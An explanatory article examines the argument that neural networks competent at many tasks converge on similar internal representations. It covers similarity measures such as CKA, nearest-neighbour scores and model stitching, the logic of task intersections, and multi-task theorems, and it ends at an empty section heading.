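# The Anna Karenina argument that competent models must represent the world alike

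## What a representation is, how two are compared, and where the argument comes from

The Anna Karenina argument is an explanation of why neural networks, the programs behind modern artificial intelligence, might come to represent the world in the same way even when they differ in design, training data and starting point. Researchers began to compare the insides of separately trained networks in the mid-2010s and often found them similar, though far from identical, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). A few studies also found more similarity among powerful models than among weak ones. The argument traces this pattern to the work that the models have to do, and it runs in four steps:

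1. To solve a task, a model needs certain information about its input, in a form that the rest of the model can use.
2. The task therefore excludes every internal representation that lacks the information or holds it in an unusable form.
3. Each further task excludes more representations.
4. Models that are competent at a great many tasks have very few representations open to them, and so end up with nearly the same one.

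The middle of this chain is close to plain logic, because an extra task can shrink the set of workable representations but never enlarge it. The last step is a stronger claim. The few representations that remain may still be very different, so the argument also needs a reason why they should resemble one another.

### A model that answers questions about cities

A network might receive the name of a city and answer questions about it, such as whether the city lies north of the equator, what its time zone is, and how far it is from Cairo. Each question is a task, which consists of a rule that assigns a right answer to every input and a measure of how good the model's answers are. The right answers depend on hidden facts about the world, called latent variables, which here are mainly the city's latitude and longitude.

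The network is made of layers. Each layer is a set of simple units (artificial neurons), and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. The activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and the inputs "Quito" and "Oslo" produce different vectors. The representation at that layer is the function that turns every input into its vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines the term the same way. The readout is the part of the network that computes a task's answer from the representation. It may be as simple as a weighted sum of the activations (a linear readout) or as complicated as several further layers.

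A representation is competent for a task if an allowed kind of readout can solve the task from it well enough. The solution set of a set of tasks contains all the representations that are competent for every task in the set. The argument is that the solution set shrinks as tasks are added, until competent models have little room to differ.

A training run starts from random numbers determined by its seed. Two networks trained the same way from different seeds end up with different individual numbers. For example, the seventh unit may respond to northern cities in one network and to ports in the other. Comparing the networks number by number is therefore pointless, and anyone who calls them alike has to explain in what sense.

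### What "alike" can mean

In the loosest sense, two representations are alike if they carry the same information, so that anything that can be worked out from one can also be worked out from the other. A network that stores latitude and longitude would then be like one that stores them in a scrambled code that takes a long calculation to undo. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered mutual information, the standard measure of this kind, and judged it not useful. If every layer of a network is invertible, every layer carries exactly the information in the input, so the measure cannot tell the layers apart. Mutual information is also too loose for the Anna Karenina argument, which concerns information in usable form.

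Two representations are alike in a stricter sense, called linear equivalence, if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. For example, one network might store latitude and longitude, and another their sum and difference. Applying such a map to a layer's activations, and its inverse to the weights that follow, leaves the network's output unchanged. But Kornblith and colleagues saw a practical problem with scores that treat linearly equivalent representations as identical. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, some linear map can turn those vectors into any other independent set, so every such representation gets the same score.

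An even stricter standard requires two representations to agree on which inputs are similar. Rotating the city vectors or enlarging them uniformly preserves this agreement, since neither changes whether Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Lisbon. Stretching the latitude axis tenfold does change some of these comparisons, although the stretched map is linearly equivalent to the original.

The strictest sense is a one-to-one match between individual units, where the two networks differ only in the order of their units. Networks that match in this way also agree on similarities, are linearly equivalent and carry the same information, but none of these properties guarantees a one-to-one match. Kornblith and colleagues describe a somewhat more lenient search from 2018, in which Wang and colleagues looked for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other through linear combinations.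 In the intermediate layers, they found only very small groups.

These distinctions limit the argument. If a linear readout can solve a task from one representation, an adjusted linear readout can solve it from any linearly equivalent one, provided the size of its weights is unrestricted. Such a task therefore cannot rule out one of these representations without ruling out the others. If two models also agree on how similar inputs are to each other, something besides the tasks must have contributed. Training is a plausible candidate because it is sensitive to scale. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps) converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, even in linear models. They also found that networks with different seeds develop similar directions of largest variation.

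### Three ways to measure likeness

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a score for agreement on similarities. Run *n* city names through two networks and write the activations into two matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per city and one column per unit, subtracting from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

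where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, but it equals a comparison of inputs. For every pair of cities, take the dot product of their vectors in the first network (a number that is large when the vectors are long and point the same way), multiply it by the dot product of the same pair in the second network, and add up the results. The denominator removes the overall scale. The outcome lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of similarities, as in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey in which CKA appears among the most widely used measures.

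Kornblith and colleagues tested the score on a case with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random seeds, then used each method to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. The right answer is the layer in the same position. Linear CKA identified it 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older family of methods, at most 15.1 per cent. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, the methods differed much less.

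CKA can give a low score to two representations that carry the same useful information. Suppose that one network stores latitude and longitude in two units, uncorrelated and with equal variance, and that another stores the same two numbers with latitude multiplied by ten. CKA gives the pair about 0.71, although any linear readout for the first has an exact equivalent for the second. Now suppose that the second network stores the unstretched coordinates plus 1,000 units of random noise, each as variable as a coordinate. CKA drops to about 0.04. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) raise this objection in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, also using 1,000 useless coordinates, and argue that the enlarged representation does not differ from the original in any way that matters. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment* (2025) analyzes how CKA can also come out too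 low when only some of the units are available, as is normal in neuroscience, where experimenters record a fraction of the neurons.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score discards most of the geometry and keeps only the neighbourhoods. For each input *i*, list its *k* nearest neighbours in network A and its *k* nearest neighbours in network B, and compute the share that the lists have in common:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

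If the three nearest neighbours of Vienna are Bratislava, Budapest and Prague in one network and Bratislava, Budapest and Munich in the other, Vienna contributes two thirds. The order of the neighbours and their distances do not affect the score. Two maps that were accurate within each continent but arranged the continents differently would score close to 1, while their CKA could be low. The two networks can take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. For example, one can compare the neighbours of a photograph in a vision model with the neighbours of its caption in a language model.

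Huh and colleagues chose this score after their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards alignment. They argue that CKA also counts agreement about unrelated things, and that it may not matter much whether two models agree on how dissimilar an orange is to Bill Gates. This is a fair reason, but the trend became less conclusive as they widened the neighbourhoods towards the whole sample, so their evidence for convergence is more about local neighbourhoods than about how models arrange the whole sample. They used ten neighbours among roughly 1,000 inputs, for which chance alone gives a score of about 0.01. The highest score they report between language and vision models is 0.16, and they leave open whether that is weak alignment or strong alignment plus noise.

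Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, replaces the comparison of geometries with a test of function. Take the early layers of network B, which compute a representation *r*, and the late layers of network A, from just after layer *ℓ* onwards. Freeze both, and train a small connecting map *s* between them, usually a linear one. The stitched model computes

$$A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r$$

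and the stitching penalty is the error of the best such model minus the error of A on its own. A penalty near zero means that A's late layers can work with what B's early layers supply, up to a simple change of coordinates. The connecting map has to stay simple, or it could learn the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers.

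The connecting map used in stitching can drop useless coordinates, but the result holds only for the task tested. Stitching is also asymmetric, since B's layers may work well in A even if A's work badly in B. A negative penalty would mean that B's layers are better than A's own. Stitching and CKA can disagree sharply. For one pair of image models, trained with and without labels, Bansal and colleagues measured CKA between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 per cent. Stitching is closer to what the argument is about, which is whether a representation holds the needed information in usable form. CKA and the nearest-neighbour score measure a similarity that the tasks alone may not enforce.

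### From Tolstoy to the platonic representation hypothesis

The name comes from the first sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, in Constance Garnett's translation: "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." Jared Diamond turned the sentence into a principle in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He read it to mean that a marriage must succeed in many respects at once, such as money, children and in-laws, and that failure in any one can ruin it. He argued that success in most important things likewise requires avoiding many separate causes of failure.

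Diamond used the principle to explain why people domesticated so few large animals. Before the twentieth century, they had domesticated only 14 species of big plant-eating mammals, and none of the 51 candidates in sub-Saharan Africa. A suitable species must have a convenient diet, grow fast, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic easily and live in herds with a hierarchy that humans can take over. Failing any one of these requirements is enough to rule a species out. Zebras fail on temper, because they bite and do not let go, while gazelles panic and batter themselves to death against fences.

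The argument about neural networks uses the same process of elimination and has the same gap. Cows, pigs and horses all passed Diamond's tests, so they share the traits the tests required, but they are still very different animals. The tests also depend on what people want the animal for. Cats and ferrets are too territorial to be herd animals, but people wanted them as solitary hunters or pets.

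Bansal and colleagues applied the name to neural networks. They contrasted two extreme scenarios: "snowflakes", in which networks that perform equally well have entirely different and incompatible internal representations, and "Anna Karenina", in which all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. If the "Anna Karenina" scenario holds, the early layers of one good network should plug into another without much loss, and layers from a better network should improve a weaker one. Their stitching experiments on image models largely supported both predictions. They suggested that the training method caused this pattern. A large network has exponentially many ways to fit its training data perfectly, and gradient descent appeared to favour those with essentially the same representations.

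In 2024, Huh and three colleagues at MIT adopted the Anna Karenina scenario and explained it in terms of tasks. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are competent for many tasks than for few, so increasingly general models have fewer possible solutions. They credit the idea to Cao and Yamins, who had called it the contravariance principle. They acknowledged that models which give the same answers on their training data may still have different internal representations, so they added two further hypotheses, that larger models are better at finding an optimal representation if one exists, and that deep networks favour simple solutions, more strongly the larger they are.

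The platonic representation hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario. It holds that successful models converge on a common representation and that this representation is a statistical model of the reality that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the objects outside. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the world that produces them is outside the cave.

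Huh and colleagues offer one concrete candidate for such a statistical model. They imagine a world of discrete events and a network trained to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. They show that, under mild conditions, the ideal network of this kind has a representation *f* in which

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

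The left side is the dot product of two observations' vectors. The fraction on the right compares how often *x_a* turns up near *x_b* with how often it turns up in general, and *c* is a constant. So similarity inside the network reflects co-occurrence in the world. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions have the same probabilities, and a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities, up to the constant. Real captions omit most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the derivation strictly holds only when no information is lost.

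The Anna Karenina scenario could be true even if the platonic hypothesis is false. If every city model learned from the same faulty atlas, the best of them might all put Quito in the same wrong place. Quanta Magazine treats convergence between models trained on the same data as the weakest evidence for the platonic claim, because stronger models may just be better at picking up the quirks of a shared dataset. It treats convergence between vision and language models as the strongest evidence. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, disputes even that evidence. The pictures and captions in the researchers' test came from Wikipedia and contained very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words.

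## How each added task rules out representations

Under Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations are competent for *N* tasks than for any smaller number *M*. They argue that each training data point and each training objective also constrains the model, so the volume of representations satisfying all the constraints must shrink as constraints accumulate.

A single training objective can contain many tasks. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in randomly removed parts of an image, and each choice of parts creates a different reconstruction task. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones, learns distances between inputs that are useful for many classification tasks. Predicting the next word of a text also requires many skills. Huh and colleagues suggest that such objectives may work better than single-task ones because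 they impose more constraints, leaving fewer and better solutions.

### The solution set as an intersection

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of representations that a model's design allows, and $\mathcal F$ the set of allowed readouts. Write $L_t(f\circ r)$ for the error on task *t* when readout *f* works from representation *r*, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that still counts as competent. The solution set of one task is

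$$S(t)=\{\,r\in\mathcal R:\ L_t(f\circ r)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } f\in\mathcal F\,\}$$

Each task may have its own readout, but all the readouts work from the same representation. The solution set of several tasks is therefore the intersection of their separate solution sets:

$$S(t_1,\dots,t_N)=S(t_1)\cap S(t_2)\cap\dots\cap S(t_N)$$

A representation that is competent for *N* + 1 tasks is also competent for the first *N*, so adding a task can never enlarge the set of competent representations.

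The intersection argument supports only a weaker version of the hypothesis. It applies only when the larger set of tasks contains the smaller one, whereas the hypothesis covers any *N* tasks and any smaller number. For example, ten questions about a city's latitude rule out fewer representations than one question about its latitude and one about its longitude. The argument also doesn't show how fast the solution set shrinks as tasks are added.

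The comparison also assumes that the allowed representations, the readouts and the error tolerance stay the same. A larger network can compute representations that a smaller one cannot, so a large network that solves many tasks may still have more solutions than a small network that solves few. Huh and colleagues therefore need their two other hypotheses, about model size and a bias towards simple solutions.

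Each data point can also be treated as a small task, that of giving the right output for one input. But more examples of the same task are a poor substitute for a new task. A theorem in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) concerns inputs made up of many binary values, only a few of which matter. Each task is to multiply together some subset of the values that matter. Even with unlimited examples of one randomly drawn task, a learner can easily end up with a representation that serves the other tasks badly, because the examples carry information only about the values that task uses. A linear readout can then solve the other tasks only if the representation has very many dimensions or the readout has very large weights.

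### A new task may exclude nothing

Suppose that three independent latent variables describe each city: latitude $z_1$, longitude $z_2$ and elevation $z_3$, each measured from its average in suitable units. A model has to compute three quantities exactly, using linear readouts:

$$y_1=z_1+z_2,\qquad y_2=z_2+z_3,\qquad y_3=z_1+z_3$$

No two of these determine the third. A representation with only two units, one for $y_1$ and one for $y_2$, is competent for the first two tasks but not the third. Any representation competent for all three tasks must hold all three latent variables in linearly readable form. Latitude, for example, equals $(y_1-y_2+y_3)/2$, so the same combination of the three readouts' weights recovers it.

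A fourth task, to compute $y_4=z_1+z_2+z_3$, would rule out no further representations. Since $y_4=(y_1+y_2+y_3)/2$, any representation that supports the first three tasks also supports this one, using half the sum of their readouts. The same is true of every other weighted sum of the three variables, however many such tasks are added. But a task that depends on the city's population would rule out every representation that lacks that information. In this example, adding tasks rules out representations only when it increases the number of independent directions the tasks cover. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) likewise defines the diversity of a set of tasks by how far they cover the space of features.

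The number of tasks also depends partly on how they are counted. One task with three outputs constrains the representation exactly as much as three tasks that each have one of those outputs. In *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, Xu and Tewari (2021) point out that in learning, too, a single task with several outputs can be equivalent to several tasks.

A new task rules out no further representations exactly when every representation that is competent for the old tasks is also competent for the new one. This is the desirable case in transfer learning, where researchers reuse a representation from old tasks to learn a new one. Xu and Tewari show that if even one representation is optimal for the old task but not for the new one, no multiple of the error on the old task is a guaranteed upper limit on the error on the new one. Easy transfer shows that a representation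 is useful for many tasks, but it is ambiguous evidence for the Anna Karenina argument. All the representations that solved the old tasks may transfer equally well, in which case the new tasks have not narrowed the choice among them.

An added task often requires less detail than an earlier one. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations contain the same information about the answers to a task, they also contain the same information about any coarser version of those answers. They tested this on image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 100 classes, which can be grouped into 20 broader ones. They froze the networks' early layers, trained new linear readouts for the 20 groups, and used stitching to measure how well one network's representation could replace another's. The replacement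 worked at least as well for the broad groups as for the fine classes, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training. Two networks that distinguish the fine classes differently may therefore still be interchangeable for the broad groups.

Even a task that does depend on a new distinction may exclude little if the distinction rarely matters. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes this exact for agents that bet on future events using a memory of what they have observed. Suppose that an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening after one history and a 10 per cent chance after another. An agent that distinguishes the two histories can win 90 per cent of its bets in both cases. An agent whose memory is the same after both can win only 50 per cent on average, which is 44 per cent below the best possible result. In general, the shortfall is at least

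$$q\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance of the two chances from one half (here 0.4), and *q* is the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges two such histories and the bet depends on the difference. If *q* is one in a hundred, the minimum shortfall is only 0.44 per cent. A standard of competence that tolerates a shortfall of 1 per cent would not exclude that memory. If *q* is zero, the minimum is zero as well, and Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can make an agent distinguish states that its goals never test.

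### Fewer solutions can be further apart

Four representations might solve the current tasks and sit at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line, where distance measures how much they differ. The distances between the six pairs are 1, 1, 8, 9, 9 and 10, with a mean of 6.3. If a new task rules out the middle two representations, the number of solutions falls from four to two, but the mean distance between them rises to 10.

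| | Before the new task | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the solutions | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Number of solutions | 4 | 2 |
| Mean distance between different solutions | 6.3 | 10 |
| Largest distance | 10 | 10 |

Two training runs may end at the same solution. If each run is equally likely to end at any available solution, the expected distance between two runs still rises, but only from 4.75 to 5. A task that instead excluded the solutions at 9 and 10 would have left two solutions only 1 apart. So whether a task makes models more alike depends on which solutions it removes and on how often training finds each of the remaining ones.

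Adding a task cannot increase the largest distance between two solutions, because any two that remain were already in the set. Tasks alone would guarantee convergence if they reduced this distance to nearly zero, but the intersection argument gives no reason to expect this.

A task can also remove the middle of the range in a simple network. Suppose a single unit stores a city's latitude multiplied by a number *a* between −10 and 10, and the readout multiplies the unit's activation by a weight no larger than 1 in size. To output the latitude, the network needs an *a* of at least 1 or at most −1. A new task that requires the latitude in units one ninth as large needs an *a* of at least 9 or at most −9. The remaining values form two narrow clusters at opposite ends of the range, and if all allowed values are equally likely, the mean distance between two of them rises from 7 to about 9.7. But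 all these representations are identical by CKA, because changing the sign or scale doesn't affect the score. Whether the remaining representations are far apart therefore depends on the measure of similarity, and the argument is incomplete without one.

Almudévar and Ortega found that real networks can solve the same task with representations of quite different geometry. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image models. When two layers had nearly identical geometry, one could almost always replace the other in stitching with little loss of accuracy. But many layers with dissimilar geometry could replace each other just as well. Because the pairs include layers at different depths, the result does not show how much two networks with the same training typically differ.

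Yamins and Nayebi's (2026) version of the contravariance principle, in *Contravariance Theory*, is about how widely the solutions to a task differ, which they call dispersion. The Anna Karenina argument depends on dispersion, but a claim about dispersion is stronger than a claim about the number of solutions and requires its own justification. Yamins and Nayebi also remark that Cao and Yamins did not mathematically define the difficulty of a task or the size of its solution set.

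### The readout decides how much a task excludes

If the readout can be any function, a task excludes only those representations that give the same vector to inputs with different right answers. A network could number the cities at random, with Quito as 17 and Oslo as 18, and use the numbers as its representation. The readout could then look up each number in a table and return the city's latitude, time zone or distance from Cairo. Adding tasks therefore can't exclude any representation that gives each city a different vector.

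Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with encrypted messages. In standard information theory, an intercepted message carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. For a reader who cannot break the code, the encrypted text is nearly worthless. Their measure of usable information therefore depends on a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors:

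$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can achieve when guessing *Y* without seeing *X*. The second is the lowest it can achieve when given *X*. The difference equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal V$ includes every predictor, but when $\mathcal V$ is limited, processing *X* can increase the difference, as decrypting a message does. A network's early layers similarly make information about *Y* easier for its readout to use.

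Linear readouts constrain how the vectors are arranged as well as what information they contain. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, use the example of four classes, which are cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. If these sit in that order around the corners of a square, a linear readout can separate any one class from the other three, or two neighbouring classes from the other two, such as animals from fruit. It cannot separate cats and oranges from dogs and lemons, because each pair lies on a diagonal and no straight line can put the two pairs on opposite sides. A linear readout can therefore make six of the seven possible divisions of the four classes into two groups.

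The seventh division excludes the square, even though it requires less detail than naming the class. The rule about coarser tasks holds only if the readout can merge classes itself, which a linear readout cannot always do. A linear readout can make all seven divisions if the four points do not lie in one plane, which requires three dimensions. More generally, Dubois and colleagues prove that for linear readouts to solve every task that depends only on the class, the class must be linearly readable and the number of dimensions must be at least the number of classes minus one. With unlimited readouts, the class only needs to be recoverable from the representation.

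A theorem in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) concerns two networks whose last representations have the same number of dimensions *d* and whose linear readouts produce exactly the same scores on every input. If the representations fill all *d* dimensions and the readouts use all of them, the two representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. In the example with latitude, longitude and elevation, two networks with three units each must therefore be linearly equivalent. If they have more units, the theorem does not cover directions that no readout uses, and the networks can differ there without affecting the answers.

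Linear tasks cannot narrow the choice further than this as long as the readout's weights can be any size. If the weights are limited, a representation that stores latitude too faintly fails, even if it is linearly equivalent to one that passes. Such limits connect the tasks to scores like CKA, which do not depend on the overall scale of a representation but do depend on how strongly it stores one variable compared with the others. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA can be understood as the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations over a range of tasks. CKA therefore reflects a particular choice of tasks and readouts.

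In a deep network, the readout from an early layer includes all the layers that follow, while the readout from the last layer is typically linear, so the tasks should constrain the form of the late layers most. But Lenc and Vedaldi, in a stitching study that Huh and colleagues cite, found early layers of image networks more interchangeable than late ones. Something besides the tasks probably makes early layers alike. For example, one or two layers can compute only fairly simple functions of the input.

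### Sharing tasks and sharing only a world

The intersection contains the representations that are competent for every task in one particular set. If two models have learned different tasks, each model's representation belongs to the solution set for its own tasks, and the two solution sets need not overlap.

If one model answers only questions about the latitude of certain cities and another answers only questions about the longitude of the same cities, each can store only the coordinate it needs. If they do, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated across the cities, linear CKA between the models is 0. Now consider a model that computes the sums $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ and another that computes latitude, longitude and elevation directly. They have no task in common, but with linear readouts their solution sets are identical, because both sets of tasks require all three latent variables and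 nothing else. For models with different tasks, the argument therefore needs the further premise that their tasks depend on the same latent variables.

Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They write that a system that predicts protein structure and a car that follows highway lanes may share very little, and that a narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

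The premise is easiest to defend for two language models that learn to predict the next word of largely the same texts, since their tasks are nearly the same. The argument depends on it much more when researchers compare a language model with a vision model. One predicts words and the other may fill in missing parts of pictures, so any convergence between them has to come from latent variables that both tasks involve. The plain intersection argument therefore does not cover comparisons between language and vision models, which offer the strongest evidence for a common representation of reality.

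Theories of transfer learning often assume that tasks share a representation. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the right answers to every task come from applying a task-specific function to one common representation, and that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how quickly a learner can find the common representation, but they cannot support the claim that real tasks have one.

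Models with different objectives can also learn different geometries from the same relation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for an idealized model of contrastive learning in *From Plato to Aristotle*. With large samples, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of the distances between inputs, so both place Vienna closer to Bratislava than to Munich. But each converts the underlying relation into distances through a different increasing function, so the distances themselves differ. The two learners would have identical nearest neighbours, but their CKA could be below 1. Experiments within the idealized model confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several predictions of this theorem and a companion one. Huh and colleagues treat objectives as constraints on representations, but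 this doesn't settle how the representations that meet those constraints will be alike.

Nayebi derives a form of convergence from explicit premises. Two agents face the same betting tasks, and both come arbitrarily close to the best possible results. The tasks test every difference between histories that matters for a confident decision. Both agents' memories are minimal, meaning they make no distinctions beyond those the decisions require. The memories are then the same up to an invertible recoding, so each can be computed from the other. They are alike only in the loosest sense, that they contain the same information, and one agent could still use a scrambled code. Without minimality, even this likeness may fail, since one agent could also remember the number of letters in each city's name and perform just as well.

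For competent models to end up with similar representations, the argument therefore needs the following premises:

1. Together, the tasks depend on all the latent variables in question, and mistakes about any of them are costly enough to make a model incompetent.
2. The models have similarly limited readouts, so that the tasks constrain the form of the information as well as its presence.
3. The competent representations that remain are close to one another by a stated measure of likeness, or training reliably finds ones that are.
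4. The models represent little beyond what their tasks require.
5. The models have the same tasks, or different tasks that depend on the same latent variables.

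## How many tasks it takes to fix a representation

In the example with latitude, longitude and elevation, three independent tasks were enough to force a competent model to represent all three latent variables. That example assumed exact inputs and exact numerical answers. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel prove in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (2024) that the same number is enough when the inputs are noisy and every question has a yes-or-no answer, provided the model gives the right probabilities.

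### Locating a city from yes-or-no questions

Their setting has *D* latent variables, which form a vector $x^*$. At each time step, a fixed function takes a new reading of this vector, with random noise added, and transforms it into the model's input. The function may scramble the reading across many dimensions, but it never turns two different readings into the same input. Each task is to decide on which side of a straight boundary $x^*$ lies. For cities on a flat map, *D* is 2, and one task might be to say whether a city is north of the equator, and another whether it is east of Greenwich. Neuroscientists often use tasks of this kind, in which an animal collects noisy evidence before it decides.

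The theorem applies to an optimal model, one that gives the correct probability of "yes" for every task, given the readings so far. It also requires some noise, at least *D* tasks, and boundaries whose directions span all *D* dimensions. Under these conditions, the model's internal state must determine the average of the untransformed readings, which is the best available estimate of $x^*$.

The proof turns probabilities into distances. After *t* readings with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the remaining uncertainty about the position is a bell curve centred on the average reading, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt t$. If $k_i$ is the distance from the average reading to boundary *i*, counted as negative on the "no" side, the correct probability of "yes" is

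$$P_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Since $\Phi$ always increases, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the model has received four readings, so that the remaining uncertainty is 5 degrees. If the model gives an 84 per cent probability that the city is north of the equator, the average reading lies 5 degrees north. If it gives 97.7 per cent for east of Greenwich, the average reading lies 10 degrees east. Together the two distances determine the point, much as a phone's distances from several masts determine its position. With only one task, the point could be anywhere on a line parallel to the boundary.

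Without noise, an optimal model would answer every question with certainty, and its answers for two boundaries would determine only which of four regions contains the city. A representation with four different vectors would then be competent. Four vectors would also be enough at the end of a noisy sequence if the model only had to pick the likelier answer. The theorem therefore requires a competent model to give correct probabilities, a stricter standard than accuracy, because the distances can be worked out only from those probabilities.

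Networks usually turn their final numbers into probabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles $\Phi$, so the average reading is approximately a linear function of those numbers. A linear readout can therefore recover it from the layer before them. The approximation is good near a boundary but worsens as the model becomes more certain. When the sigmoid's input is 2, the exact distance and the linear estimate are both about 1.2 standard deviations, but when the input is 10, the exact distance is 3.9 and the estimate is 5.9.

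Vafidis and colleagues add that the latent variables lie along perpendicular directions when there are many more tasks than latent variables and the boundaries are random. Their proof applies to the numbers that enter the sigmoids, one per task. The layer before could still store latitude and longitude along directions that aren't perpendicular, because adjusted weights would produce the same answers. If the directions in that layer are perpendicular, training must have helped make them so.

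For models that are not quite optimal, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where *N* is the number of tasks, if the errors on different tasks are independent and average zero. Independence is an optimistic assumption when tasks share a representation, because a flaw in the representation can affect many answers at once. The theorem also requires straight boundaries. The task of judging whether a city lies within 1,000 kilometres of Cairo has a circular boundary, so the argument applies only approximately, and only when the circle is large compared with the noise.

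### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers

Vafidis and colleagues tested the prediction on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. The main networks had 64 units and received 20 noisy readings of two latent variables, each scrambled by a fixed random network. After training, the researchers froze each network, fitted a linear readout for the latent variables on three of the four quadrants of the latent space, and tested it on the fourth.

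The readout explained a median of 96 per cent of the variance in the unseen quadrant across five networks, compared with 97 per cent when fitted on all four quadrants. Noise limits any model to about 97.6 per cent, so the networks were close to the best possible result. With more tasks, accuracy improved and the gap between seen and unseen quadrants narrowed. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, did better than the simpler recurrent networks. Small single-layer transformers of the GPT-2 type did very well with only two tasks.

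The researchers then varied the number of latent variables and the number of tasks. With fewer tasks than latent variables, the readout did badly on unseen regions. Once there were as many tasks as latent variables, transformers were almost always close to perfect. Recurrent networks improved abruptly when there were few latent variables and more gradually when there were many. So having enough tasks made good representations possible, but how good they were depended on the network's design. The angles between the latent directions approached 90 degrees in transformers as soon as there were enough tasks, but in recurrent networks only when tasks greatly outnumbered latent variables.

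Noise mattered, as the theorem predicts. Recurrent networks trained with noise stored their estimate of the position on a two-dimensional sheet of stable states, which a network trained without noise did not develop. With more noise during training, networks trained on three tasks did as well as networks trained on about twelve. Correlation between the two latent variables did little harm up to 0.97, but performance dropped sharply at 1, when the training data no longer contained two separate variables.

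Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this explains the convergence described by the platonic representation hypothesis, with models coming to share a representation when their tasks span the same latent variables. But their experiments measured how well a readout recovers the latent variables from each network, not how similar the networks are to each other. Two latent variables occupy few of the 64 dimensions, so a readout could recover them from two networks that differ in the rest.

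### Why all the tasks must use the same state

In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, one at a time. In one task the network had to output which of two latent variables was larger, and in the other whether their sum was positive. An extra input indicated the current task, and training alternated between the two. The network developed a separate line of stable states for each task, in different regions of its state space, and the two latent variables could no longer be recovered from its activity.

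The two boundaries span both dimensions, so the network had enough tasks, but it never had to answer both questions from the same representation. The intersection argument assumes that all readouts use the same representation of an input. When the instruction is part of the input, "Quito, first question" and "Quito, second question" are different inputs, and neither one's representation has to support both answers.

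Alternating between tasks during training does not in itself stop them from fixing a representation. Vafidis and colleagues also alternated between a set of straight boundaries and a set of curved ones, and a linear readout still explained 94 per cent of the variance in unseen quadrants. But their network answered a whole set of questions about each input, and the straight boundaries alone were enough to fix both latent variables. The experiment therefore shows only that alternating them with curved boundaries did not undo this.

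### Agents that only have to choose the better bet

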